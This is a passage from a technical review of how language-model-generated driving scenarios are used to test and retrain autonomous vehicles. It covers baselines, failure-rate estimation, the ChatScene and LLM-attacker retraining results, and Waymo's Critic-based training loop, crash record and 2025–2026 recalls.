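The older tool did badly partly because it writes coordinates directly, and only 31% of its edits were physically valid. PlannerForge passes most edits through a traffic simulator, and at least 94% of each kind were valid. Both tools use language models, and neither was compared with a short program that adds vehicles or moves the goal at random, which would need very little computation. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much the model's choices contribute. The main results also don't include a search-based method for finding failures or count distinct failures.

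PlannerForge did better than simple alternatives at two other tasks. Its first search result satisfied the request 92.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a keyword search, though it took about 22 seconds and the keyword search was almost instant. When it adjusted the planner's settings, the collision rate across 400 scenarios fell from 19.0% with the default settings to 8.4%, but an ordinary optimisation program might have found equally good settings.

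### Removing the language model and repeating the study

Few researchers have tested their systems without the language model. The clearest result comes from KG-ASG, where the collision rate was almost the same with and without it. When Chi and colleagues removed the language model's risk ratings from ROMAN, it covered fewer of the most dangerous violations. They did not replace the ratings with the penalty points that Chinese law assigns to violations, which would have shown whether ROMAN needs a language model to rate risk.

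Ghazal and colleagues' ablation compares scenarios from the same runs according to whether the larger model had given advice, rather than running the system without that model. At 60 mph, 78% of the scenarios and 77% of the collisions came after advice. The collision rate was 90.8% with advice and 92.6% without. These figures cannot show whether the advice helped, because the larger model gives advice only when the search is going badly.

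Replications by other teams are even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) replicates a study in which reinforcement learning, combined with a search for several kinds of failure at once, had outperformed random testing. The replication did not confirm this result, although a redesigned method did outperform random testing. No one seems to have published a replication of this kind for a language-model method.

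Other researchers partly check some methods by using them as baselines. ChatScene caused collisions in 82.5% of TrafficAlign's tests but in 52.4% and 75.7% of scenarios in Ghazal and colleagues' two setups. The roads and tested cars differed, and researchers may not adjust a competing method as carefully as their own.

No published study seems to compare a language-model method with random, search-based and expert-written scenarios on the same ADS while also counting distinct, avoidable failures and measuring the full cost. None of the comparisons above uses scenarios written by test engineers as a baseline.

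### Why failures found do not give a failure rate

Even a perfect comparison would not show how often the ADS fails on the road. That depends on how common each type of scenario is:

failures per million miles = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is how often scenario type *i* occurs per million miles and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the ADS fails in it. Suppose there are only three types:

| Scenario type | Occurrences per million miles | Chance of failure | Failures per million miles |
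|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in with a gap of less than 20 m | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Car driving the wrong way | 0.02 | 40% | 0.008 |

The total is 0.308 failures per million miles, and wrong-way cars account for less than 3% of it. If a tester ran each of the three scenario types 100 times, about 42 of the 300 runs would fail, nearly all of them with wrong-way cars. That 14% failure rate depends on the tester's choice of scenarios, so it doesn't measure the risk on the road.

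Generated scenarios have no value for *f*ᵢ. The closest substitute in these studies is ROMAN's 0-to-4 rating of how common each violation is. Four language models gave similar ratings, but they used the same documents. A rating of 4 also does not mean that a violation is twice as common as one rated 2.

Testers can estimate *f*ᵢ by counting events in fleet recordings and correcting for search errors. The strict search in the cyclist example returned 16 correct clips with a recall of 80%, so the estimate is 16 / 0.8 = 20 events. If a complete search finds no such event in 10 million miles, the RAND formula gives an upper limit of 3 / 10 = 0.3 per million miles, with 95% confidence. Crash databases can help with rarer events, but they leave out dangerous situations where the drivers avoided a crash.

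Generators also favour dangerous values within each type, so the chance of failure needs the kind of correction that Zoox applied to its sample of difficult scenes. Importance sampling multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in real traffic / probability that the generator produces it

Suppose 1% of real cut-ins have a gap of less than 10 m, but half of the generated ones do. Failures with small gaps get a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and all others get 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 30 of 100 small-gap runs fail and 1 of 100 other runs fails, the raw failure rate is 15.5%. The corrected rate is

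(30 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 200 = 1.3%

Here too, a single ordinary failure dominates the estimate, so the team would need many more ordinary runs to make it reliable.

Ghazal and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Feng and colleagues that builds importance sampling into the generated traffic. Importance sampling is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how likely the model was to generate a particular scenario, especially after people or programs have filtered and repaired its output. A more practical approach is to use the failures found with the model's scenarios to identify dangerous types of scenario. The team can then count each type in recorded traffic, draw new speeds and gaps from the recordings, and run the resulting scenarios to estimate *p*ᵢ. The sum will still leave out any type that the model did not generate and the testers did not think of.

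### From research systems to deployed vehicles

Nearly all these results come from Apollo, Autoware, simple planners or CARLA's own drivers, often in old versions. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study used Apollo 7.0 and a 2021 release of the simulator LGSVL. A failure in Apollo is weak evidence that a Waymo car would fail in the same way, because commercial robotaxis use different sensors and software, and their developers have already fixed many of the faults that such tests would expose.

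A testing method's performance can change with the ADS being tested. DriveFuzz recorded red-light violations in 150 of 1,000 runs with Autoware in Cao, Mao and colleagues' study, but none with Apollo in Liu and colleagues' three-hour test. When Ghazal and colleagues replaced CARLA's autopilot with a learned driver at 60 mph, the share of scenarios ending in a collision fell from 91% to about 74%, judging from the published averages. The share of those collisions that were avoidable rose from 40% to 84%.

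Realistic images also matter when testing systems that drive from camera input. *ReactBench-AD* notes that testing planners trained on real images in CARLA leaves a large gap between simulation and reality, so it tests six research models on edited real scenes instead. The best result came from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which still planned an unsafe path in 62% of scenes with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. These tests used images closer to those a deployed car would see, but they were open-loop and did not include a commercial robotaxi system.

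Comparisons also require more runs as the ADS improves. If the collision rates in the earlier example were 1.5% and 1% instead of 15% and 10%, detecting the difference would take about 7,700 runs of each method instead of 680.

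## Retraining on failures and the effect on driving performance

Finding more failures makes a car safer only if its developers can fix them without causing new ones. Sometimes they can do this by changing a rule or a map, but when the fault lies in a neural network, they usually have to retrain it on examples of the situation it handled badly. Retraining was the most common use of vision foundation models in the survey by Liao and colleagues.

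### From a failure to a retest

Suppose an ADS brakes too late and hits a car that cuts in from the right. The engineers first check that it could have avoided the crash, since training on unavoidable crashes may only make it overly cautious. A generator then produces variations with other speeds, gaps and roads. If the ADS learns by imitation, it also needs an example of the path the car should have taken in each variation. If it learns by trial and error, a reward is enough, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision. The engineers mix the new scenes with ordinary driving so that the network doesn't lose the skills it already has.

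The retrained ADS then needs several different tests. These invented results show why:

| Retest | Original ADS | Retrained ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the 200 cut-ins used for training | 80 | 4 |
| Crashes in 200 new cut-ins from the same generator, on other roads | 76 | 20 |
| Crashes in 200 cut-ins from another source | 30 | 24 |
| Hard braking for no reason in 10,000 ordinary drives | 12 | 95 |

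In the first row, retraining cut crashes by 95%, but with cut-ins from another source it cut them by only 20%. This suggests that the ADS mainly learned how this generator's cars behave. The retrained ADS also brakes for no reason about eight times as often as before, so cars behind may hit it.

The test scenes must also differ enough from the training scenes. If the training set contains a cut-in at 22 m/s and the test set contains the same cut-in at 22.5 m/s, the test almost repeats a training scene. Engineers can avoid this by keeping whole roads or whole recordings out of training.

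A small loss in ordinary driving can cancel a large gain in a rare situation. In the earlier example of failure rates, close cut-ins caused 0.2 failures per million miles. Halving that rate would prevent 0.1 failures per million miles, but one additional crash in every 10 million miles of ordinary driving would cancel the gain. By the RAND formula, ruling out such an increase with 95% confidence would take 30 million miles (3 / 0.1) without a crash of that kind. Developers therefore have to check for such losses mostly in simulation.

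### ChatScene

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) reports an early before-and-after test, and several later studies use its system as a baseline. GPT-4 writes a description of a dangerous situation and splits it into the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions. A search program finds a stored piece of Scenic code for each part and joins the pieces into a script.

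For each script and route, the system ran 50 simulations in CARLA. After every ten, it narrowed the range of each parameter to within one standard deviation of the average of the values that had caused crashes. It then kept the two crash simulations in which the tested car had the lowest overall scores.

The experiment covered eight kinds of conflict, such as an unprotected left turn, with ten routes for each. The researchers retrained a learned driver on scenes from the first eight routes and tested it on scenes from the last two. For comparison, they retrained the same original driver on scenes from four older generators. The test scenes came from all five generators, about 100 for each kind of conflict.

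| Source of the training scenes | Collision rate on the last two routes | Overall score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 55.9% | 0.632 |
| AdvSim | 21.6% | 0.806 |
| Learning-to-collide | 21.0% | 0.813 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 17.6% | 0.825 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 13.5% | 0.864 |
| ChatScene | 4.3% | 0.905 |

Collisions fell by 51 percentage points, or 92% relative to the original rate. The paper describes this as a 51% reduction. ChatScene gave the best result in six of the eight kinds of conflict. It gave the worst result when the car had to pass a parked vehicle, with a collision rate of 5% compared with 0% to 3% for the other generators.

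About a fifth of the scenes in the retest came from ChatScene, the generator also used in training, and they could account for its whole lead. If the car trained on the best older generator's scenes crashed 46 percentage points more often than the ChatScene-trained car in ChatScene's scenes, and equally often in the rest, its overall crash rate would be 46 / 5 = 9.2 points higher, which is the full gap. The published averages combine scenes from all the generators, so readers can't tell whether this happened. ChatScene also supplied five situations for each kind of conflict, while each older method supplied one. Some of its advantage may come from this variety, which engineers could also have written by hand.

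Selection may explain a small part of the fall from 55.9%, because the researchers chose the test scenes for the original car's poor performance in them, and a different car may do better without any retraining. On the full set of ten routes, the original car crashed in 72% of scenes, averaged over the five generators, while two cars trained with other algorithms crashed in 55% and 71%. The larger difference, about 17 percentage points, is far smaller than the improvement after retraining.

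It is less clear what the retrained car learned. Zhang and colleagues noticed that long training taught it to stop, which prevents many collisions but makes the car useless for transport. They therefore considered only versions that completed more than 30% of the route, and reported the one with the lowest collision rate. They chose 30% because the dangerous event usually comes after that point, but a car that stopped halfway would still have qualified. They also used the test results to choose the version, which makes the reported 4.3% somewhat optimistic. The overall score includes route completion, so its rise suggests that the car kept moving, but fewer collisions also raise the score.

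The driver's inputs add to the doubt because, like the drivers in TrafficAlign's tests, it cannot detect cars coming from the side. Its collision rate when negotiating a crossing still fell from 60% to zero, so it may have learned only to approach junctions slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the car separately for each kind of conflict. The 4.3% is therefore an average over eight retrained versions, and the experiment does not show whether the version trained on lane changes could still turn right safely. The retest contained only dangerous scenes, so it did not measure whether driving in ordinary traffic got worse.

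### LLM-Attacker

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) included ordinary traffic in the retest. It compared driving systems trained on different sets of scenes, so the results show the difference between training with and without generated attacks, not the change in the same system after retraining.

The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, writes a short program that chooses which nearby vehicles should attack the tested car. The simulator measures how often the chosen vehicles cause a crash, and the language model uses the result to revise the program. This process took about 4.4 hours on average. A traffic forecasting model then generates possible paths for the chosen attackers, and the system picks those most likely to lead to a collision.

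As the driver improves, the system recalculates the attacks to match its new behaviour. The goal is

max over π of min over *f* of *J*(π, *f*)

where π is the driver, *f* is the attack and *J* is the driver's expected reward. Training looks for the driver that does best against the attack that hurts it most. The language model has finished its work before this training starts, so it does not slow the training down.

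The researchers loaded 485 recorded Waymo scenes into the simulator MetaDrive. They trained drivers on 385 scenes, with or without attacks generated from those scenes, and kept the other 100 for testing. One comparison group faced attackers chosen using the kinetic field, a formula that estimates how much danger each moving vehicle poses.

| Training scenes | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes with one attacker | Crashes with two attackers | Route completed in recorded traffic |
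|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 22.61% | 40.25% | 45.07% | 74.48% |
| Recordings and two attackers chosen by the formula | 19.50% | 31.10% | 37.36% | 61.93% |
| Recordings and one attacker chosen by the language model's program | 13.28% | 22.78% | 29.87% | 78.61% |
| Recordings and two attackers chosen by the language model's program | 8.81% | 18.00% | 23.79% | 75.37% |

The tests with attackers used the same generator as the training. The language model's program chose the attackers for every driver, which probably favoured drivers trained against its choices. But the attackers' paths adapted to each driver, so a driver could not succeed just by memorising them.

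The recorded traffic is a fairer test because it contains no generated attacks. In that traffic, the crash rate fell from 22.61% to 8.81% while the average share of the route completed stayed about the same, so the car did not avoid crashes by stopping more often. Training against two attackers seemed to make the car more cautious than training against one, since it crashed less but completed slightly less of the route.

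The comparison with the formula is the best evidence here that a language model can help with retraining. Both groups trained against two attackers, but the group that used the formula crashed more than twice as often in recorded traffic. This gap is surprisingly large given that the two methods differed much less in separate attack tests against an already trained driver, causing crashes in 50.83% and 44.58% of scenes. Mei and colleagues repeated each training run only three times with the same random seed, so it is largely unclear how much the results would vary with other seeds.

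Even the best driver performed poorly, hitting another vehicle in about one of every 11 ordinary scenes and completing only 75% of the route on average. Collisions can account for at most about 9 percentage points of the shortfall, even if they all happened at the very start of a scene, so at least 16 points must have other causes, such as leaving the road or stopping. A method that halves the crash rate of such a driver may do much less for a commercial system whose developers have already corrected the common faults.

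### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo applies a similar loop to cars that carry passengers. Its December 2025 account describes the method but gives no results from before and after retraining.

The loop starts from one foundation model, which Waymo adapts into three large "teacher" models: a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that generates the surroundings, and a Critic that evaluates the driving. The teachers are too large to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

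In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the Driver is trained in the Simulator with rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic flags a poor manoeuvre from real driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the Driver's training data. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. Waymo releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

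Much of the outer loop is automatic because people could not watch all the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. It checks for unsafe or illegal driving, uncomfortable braking and turns that go badly. Engineers can then concentrate on the most complicated cases.

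### When the Critic shares the Driver's mistakes

Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Even with a good Critic, some of that risk remains if both models inherit the same mistakes. For example, if both fail to recognise a certain arrangement of cones as a closed lane, the Driver would enter the lane and the Critic would not flag the error.

Suppose the Driver fails 1,000 times in simulation. A Critic that misses 10% of failures, independently of their cause, overlooks 100 of them. Now suppose that half the failures come from a blind spot that the Critic shares. It misses all 500 of those and 10% of the other 500:

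500 + 0.10 × 500 = 550, or 55%

More generally, if a share *s* of the failures comes from the common blind spot and the Critic misses a share *m* of the others, then

share missed = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

If even a tenth of the failures come from the blind spot, the Critic misses 19% of all failures, nearly twice as many as before.

Retraining can make the Critic's count more misleading. Suppose retraining corrects all 450 failures the Critic caught and causes no new ones. This leaves 550 failures, of which 500 come from the blind spot. In the retest, the Critic catches 90% of the other 50. Its count falls by 90%, from 450 to 45, while the true number of failures falls by only 45%, from 1,000 to 550.

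These numbers are invented, and neither of Waymo's accounts gives the Critic's miss rate or how far its errors overlap with the Driver's. A developer could estimate both from failures found in other ways, such as through passenger complaints, police reports or bystander videos. If the Critic had flagged only 45 of 100 such failures, a shared blind spot would be a likely explanation. Waymo uses feedback from passengers and local communities to find things to improve.

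The Simulator could also inherit the same mistake. If the foundation model has learned too little about deep water, the Simulator might let a car drive through a flood that would stop a real one. The Driver would then learn to keep going, and the Critic would have no crash to detect.

### Waymo's safeguards

Waymo's foundation model passes information between its parts both as vectors that people cannot read and as structured representations, which include lists of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. A program can use the structured representations to check, for instance, whether a planned path crosses a pedestrian's position. This check does not depend on the Critic, but it fails if the model leaves the pedestrian off the list.

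On the road, a separate validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. The layer can therefore catch mistakes that training did not remove. But it is also based on AI, and Waymo writes that the foundation model supplies signals for validating paths, so the layer's errors may not be independent of the Driver's. To measure this, Waymo would have to report how often the layer blocks paths that later prove dangerous and how often it lets them through.

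The release framework combines several evaluation methods with expert judgement. It is the best chance to catch a shared mistake, provided that some of the evidence comes from outside the foundation model. That evidence could include staged events on a test track or clips that experts have labelled without seeing the Critic's output. Waymo's accounts only outline the framework and do not give the thresholds a release has to meet.

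### Waymo's crash record

Results on public roads are independent of the Critic's verdicts. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about 182 such crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected at the human rate. It had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

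The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include those in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind. A retrained ADS that braked too readily could therefore increase the number of rear-end crashes without hitting anything itself.

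In an outside comparison covering 2021 to 2024, IIHS also found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to estimate which of Waymo's crashes belonged in that group, because companies report minor incidents that human drivers usually do not.

### Five recalls

A car can have few injury crashes and still fail repeatedly in a particular situation. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

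| Recall | Unsafe behaviour | Response | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Cars drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Software update | Most of the violations now under investigation came after the update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Cars could slow down for deep water but not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy still in development in May | – |
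| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | Cars entered the zones and drove at speed | Software update and operational changes, complete on all cars by June 29 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes from October 1 to November 9 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving | Freeway rides suspended, with a remedy in development | – |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | Cars could fail to stay stopped when an officer signalled | Software update, complete on November 6 | – |

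The flooding case began on April 20, when an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, reports that the car detected the water and continued at a lower speed. The fault therefore lay in the car's response to the water. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding, which reduces the danger but does not train the cars to stop.

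In February, Waymo had used its World Model to show a simulated flood in a cul-de-sac, where a car might reasonably creep forward or turn round. A test that exposed the fault would have needed a faster road, water too deep to cross and a rule that counted continuing slowly as a failure. The recall report does not mention any simulated tests, so it is unclear whether Waymo had run such a test.

The construction-zone recall followed at least 13 events. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on May 18. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, and others may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the cars' priorities and made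 them slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight similar incidents after the update, between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides throughout the country. The new incidents may have had different causes from those in the spring. The update could also have lowered the rate of incidents without solving the problem, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period. Either way, retesting only the earlier events would not have been enough.

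NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but moved off too early. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether the software update had failed to stop the violations.

Few of these events would appear in the injury-crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

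### Separating the effect of foundation models

The crash record cannot show how much testing with foundation models contributed to the reduction in crashes, because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers rather than with Waymo cars tested without those models. Lidar, radar, detailed maps, restrictions on where the cars drive and help from remote staff could all have contributed. It is also hard to credit the newest tools, because the IIHS data, which show a similar reduction in injury crashes, ended in 2024, more than a year before Waymo announced its World Model.

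The recalls cannot show that foundation models made testing worse, either. The reports describe what the cars did on the road but not which tests they had passed beforehand. They also leave out how many faults Waymo found and corrected before release, so nobody can calculate what share the testing missed or whether older methods would have missed more.

Measuring the effect of retraining by comparing two releases on the road would take a great deal of driving. If one release had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and another, retrained on generated failures, had 10% fewer, each would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If retraining halved the crash rate, each would need 70 million miles, which is still about a quarter of all the driverless miles in Waymo's record.

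A developer could find out sooner how retraining on generated failures affects driving performance by training two copies of the same ADS, one with the generated failures and one with the same amount of other data. The developer would then test both on recorded failures that the generator did not produce and on a large sample of ordinary driving. Waymo has the recordings and computing power for this experiment, but its published accounts do not describe one.
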